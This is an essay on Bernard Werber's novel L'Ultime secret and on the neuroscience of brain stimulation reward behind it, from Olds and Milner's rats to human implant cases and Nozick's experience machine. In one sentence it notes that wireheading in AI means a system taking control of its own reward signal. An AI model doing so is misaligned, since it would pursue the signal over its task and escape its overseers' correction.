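# Bernard Werber's novel "L'Ultime secret": the brain's pleasure centre, motivation and the chess match against a computer

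## The novel, its plot and its author

*L'Ultime secret* ("The Ultimate Secret") is a French thriller about the human brain, which the Paris publisher Albin Michel brought out in November 2001. Its author, Bernard Werber, is a novelist and former science journalist, and its heroes, Lucrèce Nemrod and Isidore Katzenberg, are also science journalists. They investigate the death of Samuel Fincher, a brain doctor who died on the evening he won the world chess title from a computer. Their investigation centres on what makes people act. The answer draws on a real discovery from the 1950s, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will work to receive an electric current in certain parts of the brain.

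LibraryThing, a catalogue compiled by readers, lists the book as the second of three in the series *Isidore et Lucrèce*, after *Le Père de nos pères* (1998) and before *Le Rire du Cyclope* (2010). In the first novel, someone murders a palaeontologist who claimed to know where humanity comes from. The police close the case, and Lucrèce, a young reporter, turns for help to Isidore, who has left the profession. *L'Ultime secret* has the same structure, in which a scientist dies with a secret and a second plot runs alongside the inquiry, but its main question is what drives us rather than where we come from.

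### A science journalist's fiction

Werber was born in Toulouse in 1961 and began writing stories for a fanzine at fourteen. According to his biography on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, he later spent about ten years as a science journalist, working for the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* and for *Eurêka*, the magazine of the Cité des sciences in Paris. He found success as a novelist in 1991 with *Les Fourmis*, whose heroes are ants.

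Booksellers usually shelve Werber under science fiction, but he prefers the label "philosophy-fiction", which Bergeron (2019), in *Bernard Werber, l'explorateur d'idées*, traces to a 2005 interview. Werber explained there that philosophy-fiction is made from new ways of thinking, while science fiction is made from technology. The distinction is a little convenient, since this novel has a thinking computer on its first pages, but it helps readers know what to expect. Werber starts from an idea and follows it as far as it will go, and whether the device in the story could really work is secondary.

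Bergeron, who teaches French literature at the University of New Brunswick, also describes Werber's habit of building his inventions from existing material. *Le sixième sommeil* (2015) takes the familiar stages of sleep and adds a sixth, supposedly out of reach, which a secret research project is trying to enter. In *Demain les chats* (2016), a laboratory cat has a USB socket wired to its brain and learns about human civilisation from the internet. Bergeron's essay discusses these later books but not *L'Ultime secret*. The pattern also fits that novel well, because it takes a famous animal experiment and imagines what somebody might do with it in a human being.

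The novel opens with three epigraphs. One attributes to Albert Einstein the claim that we use only 10% of our mental capacity. Another, on the awkwardness of studying the brain with a brain, comes from Edmond Wells, a character in Werber's earlier novels. The last is a version of Murphy's law: most great discoveries happen by mistake. Only the Einstein line looks like a scientific fact, and it is false. People use all of their brain, and nobody has traced the remark to Einstein. The book's later scientific claims deserve checking too.

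### Victory and death in Cannes

Chapter one consists of a single question, "What makes us act?" In chapter two of the Russian edition, *Последний секрет* (Werber, 2019), an exhausted man in horn-rimmed glasses is playing chess on the stage of the Palais des Festivals in Cannes, in front of some 1,200 spectators. His opponent, Deep Blue IV, is a steel cube a metre high with a mechanical arm and a small camera on a tripod. It holds the world title and is named after the real IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The match has lasted a week, the score is 3–3, and the deciding game has been going for six hours.

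Werber describes the two players' moves as two chains of parts. The human chain runs from the chessboard to the eye, the optic nerve, the visual area at the back of the brain, the cortex, the spinal cord and finally the muscle of a finger. The computer's chain runs from the chessboard to a lens, an optical cable, a motherboard and a chip. The passage puts a short anatomy lesson in the middle of a suspense scene, which is typical of how Werber teaches in the book. A fly that has been buzzing around the hall then settles on the board. With seconds left on the clock, Fincher reaches for the king, changes his mind and brings the white bishop down on the fly, which gives checkmate. Werber leaves it unclear how much the fly had to do with the move.

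Fincher sets out the novel's main theme in his victory speech. He argues that a computer should always beat a person because it has no moods, so it takes no pride in a good move and does not lose heart after a bad one. But it also has no reason to win. Victory would not have brought Deep Blue IV more electricity or memory, and it had no fear of being switched off. Fincher wanted to avenge Kasparov and a fictional champion, Leonid Kaminsky, who had lost to Deep Blue III in Cannes a year earlier. He says that motivation carried Odysseus across the Mediterranean and Neil Armstrong to the Moon, and that humanity will decline when it no longer wishes to surpass itself. He also attributes his win to a "secret spring", which he does not explain. The audience can take the phrase as a figure of speech, but the rest of the novel follows a search for something inside the skull.

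Fincher dies that same night in a villa on the Cap d'Antibes. The television news reports no sign of a break-in and no wound on the body. His fiancée, the Danish model Natacha Andersen, called the police and told them she had killed him while they were making love. The reporter suggests "death from love" and then, in the confusion around the stretcher, lifts the sheet for the camera, revealing a look of perfect ecstasy on Fincher's face.

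More than 900 kilometres away, Isidore Katzenberg records the bulletin on videotape, hesitates over the telephone, and takes a taxi through the rain to Montmartre. He rings Lucrèce Nemrod's doorbell, and she keeps the chain on while she looks at him.

### The inquiry and the parallel story

The pair go south to the Cannes morgue and then to a strange psychiatric asylum that uses its patients' particular talents, according to the publisher's summary of the 2003 paperback, reproduced in SIDE's *L'Ultime secret*, a book exporter's catalogue entry. According to the television obituary in the opening chapters, Fincher, a neuropsychiatrist, became head of the Sainte-Marguerite hospital, on one of the Lérins islands off Cannes, at the age of forty-two. He enlarged the buildings and introduced new rules of psychiatry, despite furious opposition from colleagues, especially the Parisian ones. Werber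 calls the first act of the book "The Master of the Madmen".

This half of the novel shows Fincher from the outside after his death, through his body, his fiancée, his workplace and his reputation. The journalists also argue about motives here and try to list them. In an exchange that one Bulgarian reader copied out on Goodreads, one speaker wonders whether they have overlooked the wish to be reassured. The other replies that this is less a motive than a handbrake, and that many people drive with it on because they are afraid of speed.

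The other storyline, told between these chapters, follows Jean-Louis, who also goes by U-lis. It tells the reader things that Lucrèce and Isidore have yet to find out, so the book is only partly a puzzle. Much of its tension comes from watching the two approach something the reader has already seen. Not everyone enjoys the wait. Blue Le Berre, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2025, found the journalists slow and understood what had happened in half the time they took. Another reviewer there, Yves, thought the plot easy to guess and kept reading only to learn how the murder was done, but a third, Evgeniia, guessed neither the secret nor the killer before the end.

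The publisher's text for the first edition, in SIDE's *L'Ultime Secret*, reveals more of the plot than the paperback's. It dates the first tool to two million years ago, the first artificial intelligence programs to fifty years ago, and machines that think for themselves to five years ago. Then, a week ago, "un cerveau humain aidé d'un ordinateur" (a human brain aided by a computer) reached the Ultimate Secret. A Goodreads reviewer, Mike Rozental, describes a genius in the story who shares his mind with an AI. Outside fiction, people with locked-in syndrome have the most to gain from such a partnership. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually able to move only their eyes, and a computer that detects their slightest signals may be their only way to write.

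Fincher's death turns out to be murder. The secret is a location in the brain, which Seongha Yi, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2018, describes as a single spot that anyone could find with a set of coordinates. This is the pleasure centre, the popular name for brain regions whose electrical stimulation an animal or person will work to repeat, though the novel treats them as one point. Stimulating the brain's reward system directly, instead of doing what normally activates it, is called wireheading. In AI, the word means that a system takes control of its own reward signal.

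The paperback's summary raises the question of whether Fincher had found something that should have stayed hidden. Wireheading makes this a serious question, since a person who could produce the reward at will might have little use for chess or love. The novel leans towards secrecy. According to the summary on *The Ultimate Secret*, the page of its Bulgarian publisher, Colibri, the discoverer has tried to keep the finding from humanity. In reality, Olds and Milner published their finding in a scientific journal in 1954.

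At the end, the two journalists, Lucrèce and Isidore, outwit the genius with the AI and become a couple. The reviewer Rozental refuses to believe that they could outwit the genius. Rozental is also annoyed that the only person who could have changed something for the better loses the chance because of what Rozental calls a banal fear of progress.

One character in the novel disputes Fincher's theory of motivation. In a passage that the Goodreads reviewer Laure quotes, the character agrees that some small, almost unnameable thing separates people from even the most complex machines. Fincher called it motivation and gave it a location in the brain, but the character would place it somewhere "entre l'humour, le rêve et la folie" (between humour, dream and madness).

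### Translations and sales

The novel has been widely translated, but not into English. According to *Bernard Werber*, a biography on the bookseller Google Play, Werber's work has been translated into more than thirty languages, but only his first book, *Les Fourmis*, has appeared in English, as *Empire of the Ants*. "The Ultimate Secret" is therefore a literal translation of the French title, not the title of an English edition.

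Werber is only modestly famous outside France, except in South Korea. *L'Ultime secret*, known there as *뇌* ("The Brain"), has sold over a million copies in the country, according to Asia Business Daily's *Han River's 'We Do Not Say Goodbye' is a Truly Well-Written Work*. Two of his other titles have also passed a million, and his books have sold more than 12 million copies in Korea in total. In 2016 the bookshop chain Kyobo ranked him first among all novelists by sales over ten years. PaperBackSwap lists his worldwide sales as 15 million, without a date, so either that figure is old or most of his readers are Korean, or both.

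### What critics and readers made of it

Bergeron remarks that literary critics take little notice of Werber's novels and that Werber in turn cultivates his readers. He tells them what music was playing while he wrote, and leaves blank pages at the end of some books for their own dreams or past lives. Bergeron credits Werber with a recognisable signature and a restless curiosity, but complains of kitsch and candy-pink ideal societies. Bergeron concludes that Werber is "meilleur fabulateur que romancier", a better inventor of stories than novelist, and should be read a little at a time. Bergeron considers the *Encyclopédie du savoir relatif et absolu*, a collection of more than a thousand short entries on curious subjects, the key to Werber's imagination because readers can dip into it.

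That judgement concerns the whole body of work, but the Goodreads reviews of *L'Ultime secret* support it fairly well. About two thirds of some 2,900 ratings are four or five stars, and the average is roughly 3.9 out of 5. Readers most often praise the material, such as the explanations of the brain and the odd central fact, and enjoy learning something as they read. One reader came to the book because a psychology professor had recommended it. Another, writing in 2025, was struck by how clearly Werber had foreseen artificial intelligence in a novel from 2001.

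Most of the complaints are about what Werber does with that material. Carlo Hublet suspected him of having fun at the readers' expense by passing off commonplaces as science in an incoherent story. Samsam objected to the clichés about women and to a strangely passive idea of their part in sex, a serious charge against a plot that begins with a genius dying in a model's arms. Several readers who had enjoyed the story leading up to the secret were disappointed by the secret itself.

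Seongha Yi's review makes that last objection most precisely. Yi praises the pace and the scientific passages but gives the novel three stars because of the ending. Werber insists throughout on the complexity of the brain, then makes the answer a single spot with coordinates, which Yi calls "a gross oversimplification". Whether this weakens the story is a matter of taste, and plenty of readers found the ending thrilling, but experiments can settle whether it oversimplifies the brain.

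## Is there one centre behind every motive?

The novel makes two claims about the pleasure centre, and either could be true without the other. The first is that every motive works by activating the same place in the brain. The second is that a current sent straight to that place outweighs anything else a person might want.

Both claims come from Fincher's principle that we must look for the source of all our behaviour "au coeur de notre cerveau" (at the heart of our brain), as quoted from the paperback summary in SIDE. Few neuroscientists would dispute that behaviour comes from the brain, but Werber makes a narrower claim. The journalists' list of motives starts with the end of pain and the end of fear and moves up to higher motives, and in the novel all of them lead to one location in the brain. The summary also says that the ending is based on a little-known but real discovery. The discovery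 is certainly real, but by 2001 psychologists had been studying it for almost half a century.

### What Olds and Milner did

In 1953 James Olds, a young psychologist from Harvard, was learning to do animal experiments in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. His supervisor was Peter Milner, an engineer turned psychologist. According to *Olds et Milner*, by the historian of neuroscience Barbara (2019), Hebb had suggested putting electrodes in the reticular formation, a region deep in the brain that helps control waking. Milner had already tried this, and the rats seemed to dislike it, but one of Olds's rats behaved quite differently.

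Olds told the story in *Scientific American* in 1956, in a passage that HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints. He put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A. The rat kept going back. Olds at first took this for curiosity. The next day he rewarded each step towards corner B with a shock, and the rat was there within five minutes. On a T-shaped platform it learned to turn right for the shock, then left when Olds reversed the rule. Finally, he kept it without food for 24 hours and put mash at the end of each arm, with the shock available halfway down the right one. The rat stopped halfway and never went on to the food.

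The electrode had missed its target. Barbara writes that Milner asked for a check, and an X-ray showed the tip in the septum, an area towards the front of the brain. In Barbara's version, the discovery came when the rat pressed a lever over and over, but Olds's own account and the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) both place the lever later. According to the memoir, Olds delivered the first shocks himself with a hand-held button. He went home announcing a real discovery, one that would not evaporate the next day, and demonstrated it to the laboratory on the Monday.

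To measure the odd effect they had observed, Olds and Milner used a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal can work for a reward while the experimenter counts its responses. Their first rat learned to press the lever in two to five minutes, and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter switched off the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When the current was on again, a single shock given by the experimenter was enough to restart the pressing.

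Switching the current on and off was the basic control, because the rat and the lever stayed the same. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported the same contrast in a group of animals. Rats with electrodes in the septal area spent 75 to 92% of the time responding when the lever worked and 6 to 21% when it did not, according to SimpleStudy's school revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Olds and Milner concluded that they had perhaps found a system in the brain whose job is to reward behaviour. Psychologists now call the effect brain stimulation reward: an animal repeats whatever brought on electrical stimulation of certain brain regions.

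Other researchers had found places in the brain where stimulation drove animals away. Barbara points out that those results were easy to criticise, since an electrode might have hit a nerve pathway that carries pain. Results in which a rat returns for more stimulation are much harder to dismiss.

### Many places, and different motives

Olds spent the next few years finding out where the effect occurred. His review of the results in *Science*, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), reads almost like an advance reply to Werber. It describes a box with a pedal that delivered at most half a second of current per press, so a rat had to let go and press again to get more. The pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, so even without current, rats stepped on it about 25 times in their first hour while looking out, and five times an hour or fewer after that. At sites where the current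 was rewarding, rats pressed 200 times or more even in the first hour. At sites where it was punishing, they pressed only two or three times in the whole experiment.

In one early experiment Olds placed 76 electrodes in an attempt at a random sample of the midbrain and forebrain. At 36 of them the rats stimulated themselves repeatedly, at 11 they avoided the current, and at the remaining 29 it made no difference either way. A single centre could hardly produce a hit at nearly half of the places tried. The rates also varied enormously with the site:

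| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum (part of the midbrain) | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

Olds inferred that the pressing rate depends largely on how many rewarding cells surround the electrode's tip, since a stronger current reaches cells further away. In one narrow band of the septal area, rats reached their full rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150, apparently because there were no more rewarding cells nearby to recruit. The rate in the top row, nearly two presses a second, may therefore reflect how densely such cells are packed more than how good the current feels, and it does not necessarily show where the secret is located.

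Olds also used a maze to test whether the rats were seeking the stimulation or whether the shock merely set off a compulsion to press. Hungry rats had to run through the maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains, and he timed the first run of each day, before they had felt any current that day. Those runs averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. The rats therefore remembered the stimulation overnight and ran to get it again.

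The strongest evidence against a single centre concerns hunger and sex. At some sites rats pressed faster when they were hungry, while at others the pressing depended on male hormones. One castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but would not press even for 55 when it was low. Olds then compared the two effects in 16 animals. Testosterone lowered the rate at sites where hunger raised it, and raised the rate where hunger lowered it. If both motives acted through one centre, both should have changed the rate in the same direction.

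The sites also responded differently to drugs. The tranquilliser chlorpromazine stopped a rat with an electrode in the back of the hypothalamus from pressing, but hardly affected rats with electrodes at the front. Olds concluded that the sites sensitive to the drug could not be essential to all reward.

The lowest motives on the journalists' list, ending pain and fear, resemble those in the theory that Olds was attacking. Many psychologists of the time held that reward is only relief. In their view, hunger or injury overstimulates the nervous system, and whatever reduces the stimulation feels rewarding. Olds objected that his rats were working to add stimulation to their brains. He also found that reward and punishment had anatomically separate mechanisms. Avoiding something bad and pursuing something good therefore seem to be partly different processes, and a continuous ladder of motives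 hides that difference.

### A secret with published coordinates

Olds and Milner published their finding openly, unlike the novel's discoverer, and named the septal area in their paper's title. Barbara notes that *The Montreal Gazette* announced the discovery of the brain's pleasure area in 1954, and two years later Olds explained it to general readers in *Scientific American*.

Olds's 1958 article maps how much current an electrode in the rat's hypothalamus needed before hunger affected lever-pressing. The amount shrank as the electrodes approached a point 9 millimetres below the top of the skull, 1.25 millimetres to the side of the midline and 4 millimetres behind a standard landmark on the skull. Anyone with the right equipment could have used these coordinates to find the point in another rat. But this was a point for food reward only, and Olds immediately warned against calling it a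 food-reward "center", because he had found similar links with hunger in several places further forward.

*Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended the finding to primates in the same month as Olds's review. By 1979, when *Brain stimulation and reward* surveyed the first 25 years of research, researchers could readily reproduce self-stimulation in many brain areas. The effect was especially reliable in cell groups and fibres that use monoamines, a family of chemical messengers that includes dopamine and serotonin.

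The medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, connects many of these places, and stimulation has its strongest effects along it. Some of its fibres carry dopamine from the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of cells in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens in the forebrain. Food, sex and electrical stimulation all release dopamine there. The current seems to activate the dopamine cells indirectly, by first exciting other fibres that run down the bundle. This tract is not the only route, since rats work about as hard for stimulation of the raphe nucleus, the source of most of the forebrain's serotonin.

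Werber is right that very different rewards share machinery in the brain, and this was a reasonable premise for a novel. But the shared part is a circuit that spans several regions and is intermixed with systems for particular needs. A surgeon could place an electrode at many points in it, and the results would differ at each.

### Wanting and liking

Olds counted how often the rats pressed a lever, which didn't show whether they enjoyed it. The name "pleasure centre" assumes that they did, but it stuck. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain". Barbara explains that for a strict behaviourist, a reward was simply whatever made an animal repeat an action, and the pleasure was other people's interpretation.

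Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, found a way to study wanting, which is being driven to get something, separately from liking, which is enjoying it. How hard an animal works for something shows how much it wants it. Berridge measures liking by facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, whether or not they worked for it.

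In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tried this on rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, where a current makes many animals start eating. The current sent the rats to their food but didn't seem to make it taste better. When the experimenters ran a sugar solution into their mouths during stimulation, the rats didn't lick their lips more, as they would have if they had liked the taste more. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust. The current had increased their wanting while leaving their liking unchanged or slightly lower.

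This helps explain a puzzle in Olds's data. He had found that the electrodes that made rats eat more were usually also the ones they pressed the pedal fastest for. That is easier to explain if the current produces wanting, which keeps an animal at the pedal, than if a reward is supposed to reduce a need. But Berridge and Valenstein measured how the rats reacted to sugar, so their experiment can't rule out that the current itself gives some pleasure that doesn't show on a rat's face.

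Dopamine turned out to be involved mainly in wanting. When Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' forebrains, the animals stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help, yet they still licked their lips at sugar as before. Berridge's group later found places in the brain that increase liking. One of them, in the nucleus accumbens, is only about a cubic millimetre and responds to opioids, the brain's own relatives of morphine. It is closer to Werber's tiny spot than anything Olds found, but there are several such places, and they are not the ones that keep a rat pressing thousands of times an hour. Robinson and Berridge still defended the distinction between wanting and liking in a 2025 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, and explained addiction as wanting that grows without a matching growth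 in liking.

Motivation can occur without pleasure in the brain, which is a bigger problem for the novel than the number of sites. Fincher's secret is supposed to be the strongest motive because it is the greatest pleasure, but a device could make somebody desperate for the next pulse without making them happy.

### People who held the switch

Unlike rats, people can describe what the current feels like. The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients in the 1950s, and he gave some of them a button to stimulate their own brains.

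The case of Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, closely resembles the novel. In 1972 Heath reported that the stimulation gave the man "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". The patient protested each time the staff took the unit away, and pleaded to stimulate himself just a few more times. This is the case people usually cite to show that a human would behave like Olds's rats.

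Heath's earlier report, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), is less often quoted but more informative. One patient, who had narcolepsy, pressed a button connected to his septal area frequently and sometimes frantically. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one, and he sometimes described the result as a nervous feeling. Another patient, who had epilepsy, most often chose a site in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, even though stimulation there irritated him. He kept pressing because it seemed about to bring back a memory he could not quite grasp, so the number of presses was not a measure of his pleasure.

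Heath's reports give good reason for caution because his patients were ill and depended on the hospital, and he was both their doctor and the theory's proponent. B-19 was gay, and the stimulation was part of an attempt to make him heterosexual. This gave the experimenters a strong interest in reporting pleasure and the patient reasons to please them. Ethicists have since condemned the experiments of that period and called some of them dubious even by the standards of the time.

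The clearest case of compulsive self-stimulation was unintended. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in a part of the right thalamus that relays sensations from the body. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic feelings. According to an excerpt from the paper in Gizmodo's *The curious case of a woman addicted to her brain implant*, she found continuous stimulation at three quarters of the maximum most pleasurable, and often added short bursts at full strength. She felt strong sexual arousal, but the bursts never brought her to orgasm.

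At the worst point she stimulated herself all day. A longer extract in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes how she neglected her hygiene and her family, developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to increase the current. Over two years she also developed anxiety attacks and a sense of unreality, drank too much water and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break.

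The question in the paperback's blurb is whether one can die of pleasure. The woman's heart suddenly raced several times, so the physical danger was real, but little in the report resembles the ecstasy on Fincher's face. Her electrode was also outside the medial forebrain bundle and the septal area, which is another reason to doubt that there is a single centre.

A single case can prove that something is possible, and Portenoy and colleagues claimed roughly that much when they wrote that theirs establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. It cannot show how often this happens, because doctors write up the woman with the ulcerated finger and not the patients who use their stimulators as instructed. Mind Hacks mentions a similar report from 2005, which makes a fluke less likely but gives no rate. Nor can a single case show how much of her behaviour was due to the electrode's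 position and how much to the person, her illness and her ability to turn the dial herself.

Earlier experiments on rats had given mixed evidence about how far the current overrides everything else. To get more of it, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would bear for a meal. Olds estimated that the drive was in some cases at least twice as strong as that hunger. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24, so it seemed to reach a point where it had had enough.

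Werber's second claim therefore holds in a weaker form. At some sites, in some individuals, direct stimulation can override concern for food, family and self-respect for long periods, so a thriller based on it needs only a little exaggeration. But stimulation does not reliably suppress every other motive. Even Portenoy's patient sometimes wanted her access limited, though never for long.

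## Who controls a person whose reward can be switched on?

A device that delivers reward straight to the brain creates two dangers. People who control the switch themselves may stop caring about anything else, as Portenoy's patient did when she neglected her family to turn her dial all day. If someone else controls the switch, the user may keep all their ordinary interests and still end up doing what that person wants. Giving the patient's dial to someone else would have protected her from the first danger but exposed her to the second.

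Samuel Fincher still acts like a man who cares about his life. He runs a hospital, has a fiancée and beats the best chess computer in the world. If stimulating his pleasure centre controls him, it does so by making him more ambitious.

### What did Fincher agree to?

Werber plants some clues in the opening chapters. A television reporter explains that Fincher took up chess late, whereas most leading players start as small children, yet he became a candidate master within a year and a master soon after. Three months before the night in Cannes, he beat the champion Leonid Kaminsky. In his victory speech, Fincher begins a sentence with "My", breaks off, and starts again by crediting his secret spring. So he knew about the spring and preferred not to explain it.

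Werber holds back who operates the switch, what triggers it and whether Fincher could have stopped it, because the mystery depends on those answers. The clues fit a bargain in which somebody else, most plausibly the genius who shares his mind with an AI, would send Fincher a pulse when he won and nothing when he lost. If Fincher had controlled the switch himself, it is hard to see why he would have played chess for six hours to earn a pulse he could have given himself at once.

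Even if Fincher agreed to such a bargain sincerely, he might not be able to stop. He could weigh the plan as a doctor before the first pulse, but once he had felt the current, his desire for more would affect any decision about whether to continue. Odysseus, one of the heroes of Fincher's speech, got past the Sirens by giving his crew control over him. He had them tie him to the mast and told them beforehand to ignore any order to untie him. The crew gained nothing from his helplessness and untied him once the ship was out of earshot, but a partner who wants Fincher to keep winning has a reason to keep control of him.

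The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire is a person's own if the person wants to be moved by it. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving would go away, while a willing addict is glad to have it. Fincher seems thoroughly willing on stage, and he has his own reasons to win, since he wants to avenge Kasparov and Kaminsky. By Frankfurt's standard, chess is still Fincher's own goal, even if a pulse helps him to pursue it.

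A partner who can reward Fincher's chess moves can also reward him for approving of that partner. If Fincher received a pulse whenever he thought well of the arrangement, his approval would be no evidence in its favour. His behaviour once the pulses stopped would be better evidence.

Psychologists have tried something like this with a much weaker reward. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised certificates to nursery-school children who already liked drawing. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had never received one. Children who had received a certificate as a surprise drew as much as ever, so the damage came from promising the reward rather than giving it. Later researchers disputed how general the effect is, and findings about certificates may not apply to brain stimulation.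 Still, the study suggests that rewarding Fincher for victories could have worn away any love of the game he started with.

### Food or the current

The best-known evidence for the first danger comes from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Hungry rats with electrodes in the septal area or the hypothalamus could press a bar for food. Food and stimulation were available together for only a limited time each day, so time spent on one left less for the other. Some rats kept working for the current and went without food to the point of starvation.

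This is stronger evidence than a high rate of pressing, because the rats gave up food they needed to stay alive. But the time limit forced a choice that an animal with food available all day wouldn't face, so the experiment can't show that a rat would starve if it could eat at any time. It also can't show that the rats weighed food against pleasure, because a rat doesn't know how many days it can survive without a meal, or that the session will end before it eats.

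Hunger may even have made things worse. Olds had seen it speed up pressing at some sites, and in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), depriving rats of food often made them stimulate themselves much more. A rat that skipped a meal for the current might therefore have found the current more attractive the next day, when it most needed to eat. If so, hunger still motivated the rats, but it drove them to press for the current instead of eating.

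The electrode's position also matters here, since some of Olds's rats pressed the lever until they were exhausted, while others slowed down drastically after four to eight hours. Depending on where the surgeon had put the implant, a person might be in mortal danger or might only lose a few hours.

### An earlier death by ecstasy

The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven put a victim of the pleasure centre into a detective story before Werber did. He published it in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and later renamed it "Death by Ecstasy". Owen Jennison, who comes from the asteroid belt settlements, lies dead in a locked apartment in Los Angeles. A droud, a device that feeds current to the pleasure centre, is plugged into the back of his head. He seems to have starved to death while stimulating himself. His friend Gil Hamilton refuses to believe that Jennison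 would kill himself or become a "wirehead", Niven's word for an addict of this kind, and suspects foul play.

Jennison's death obviously resembles Fincher's, although both writers could have taken the idea from the same rat experiments. In each story an investigator has to work out whether a man who died of pleasure was a victim. But Jennison's death is slow and lonely, and resembles the starvation of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, while Fincher dies suddenly in his fiancée's arms on the best night of his career.

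Hamilton's suspicion also makes the two dangers harder to separate. A murderer could give Jennison the switch without steering him afterwards, since Jennison's own use of it would kill him and the death would look like suicide. Consent to the implant therefore matters even when the victim controls every pulse.

Niven later invented the tasp, a device that stimulates a person's pleasure centre from a distance and without surgery. People in his stories regard using it on someone without permission as a violation, although the target feels only bliss. That reaction is sensible, because the target has lost a say in what happens inside their own head and may now want more stimulation from whoever holds the tasp.

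### What is lost if the pleasure is real?

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard way to ask whether anything would be wrong with stimulation that was safe, voluntary and truly pleasant. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences in advance, come out briefly to choose the next two, and never notice while inside that none of it is real.

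Nozick thought we would refuse the machine, and he concluded that something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside. We want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing it. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and a body floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that other people designed.

Jennison loses everything that Nozick lists. An electrode is also worse than Nozick's machine in one respect, because it gives pleasure without even the illusion of writing a novel or making a friend. It may not give pleasure either, since wanting can grow without liking.

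Fincher is a harder case because he really does beat Deep Blue IV. He could still lose the connection between his pleasure and what he takes pleasure in. A player can ordinarily treat joy after a good game as a sign that something has gone well. But if Fincher's partner chose to send a pulse after a dull game or a crime, it would feel the same, so Fincher could no longer learn from his enjoyment what was worth doing.

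One reply to Nozick is that people refuse the machine because they dislike giving up the life they know, whether or not that life is real. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a survey published in 2010. He asked students to imagine they had been living in the machine all along and could now leave it. Close to half of those who were told nothing about their real lives preferred to stay, whereas nearly all of them should have chosen to leave if contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed.

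The reply weakens Nozick's appeal to what we would choose, but it doesn't show that only pleasure matters. A student who stays in the machine may be thinking of parents and friends, whom the student loves even though the machine supplied them. An electrode in the hypothalamus would offer no such attachment to particular people.

### Rats with a remote control

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu, Hawley and their colleagues (2002) showed how an outsider can use reward to steer an animal. They put one electrode in each rat's medial forebrain bundle and others in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. An operator controlled a stimulator in the rat's backpack by radio, from as far as 500 metres away according to Genome Biology (2002).

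A pulse through an electrode in the whisker area on one side was the signal to turn that way. If the rat turned correctly, the operator rewarded it with a pulse through an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, which also encouraged it to keep moving forward. The rats learned this in a tight figure-of-eight maze, and the operators could then guide them through open spaces, pipes and heaps of concrete rubble. More troublingly, Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that the rats also went into brightly lit, open areas, which they would instinctively avoid.

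But the operators couldn't make a rat do whatever they liked. The science-news site innovations-report said that even continuous stimulation failed to make one jump from a dangerous height. "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," Talwar told Clarke in *Here come the Ratbots*. He added that the animals lived as long as other rats and behaved normally without the backpack, but agreed that the ethics needed debate. The steering was a fast form of ordinary training, with both the instruction and the reward delivered directly to the brain.

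The experiment shows that a person who controls a rewarding current can overcome some of an animal's natural reluctance. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could steer a person through a career. The rats were rewarded within moments of the right move, and a delay of only one second between pressing a lever and receiving the current can reduce how much a rat presses. Fincher's final game lasted six hours, so a pulse at checkmate would have to strengthen a decision he had made hours earlier, in the opening.

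People can bridge that gap by understanding the deal. Fincher could know at the first move that a pulse was waiting at the end, and plan accordingly. But this makes him more like an employee, or an addict with a single dealer, than a rat with a backpack. Unlike the rat, he could also recognise that the deal was a way of controlling him, bargain over it or tell the police. His freedom would depend largely on what happened when he refused. The pulse was a bribe if he merely missed a pleasure, but if going without had become unbearable, his partner could threaten him just by withholding the pulse.

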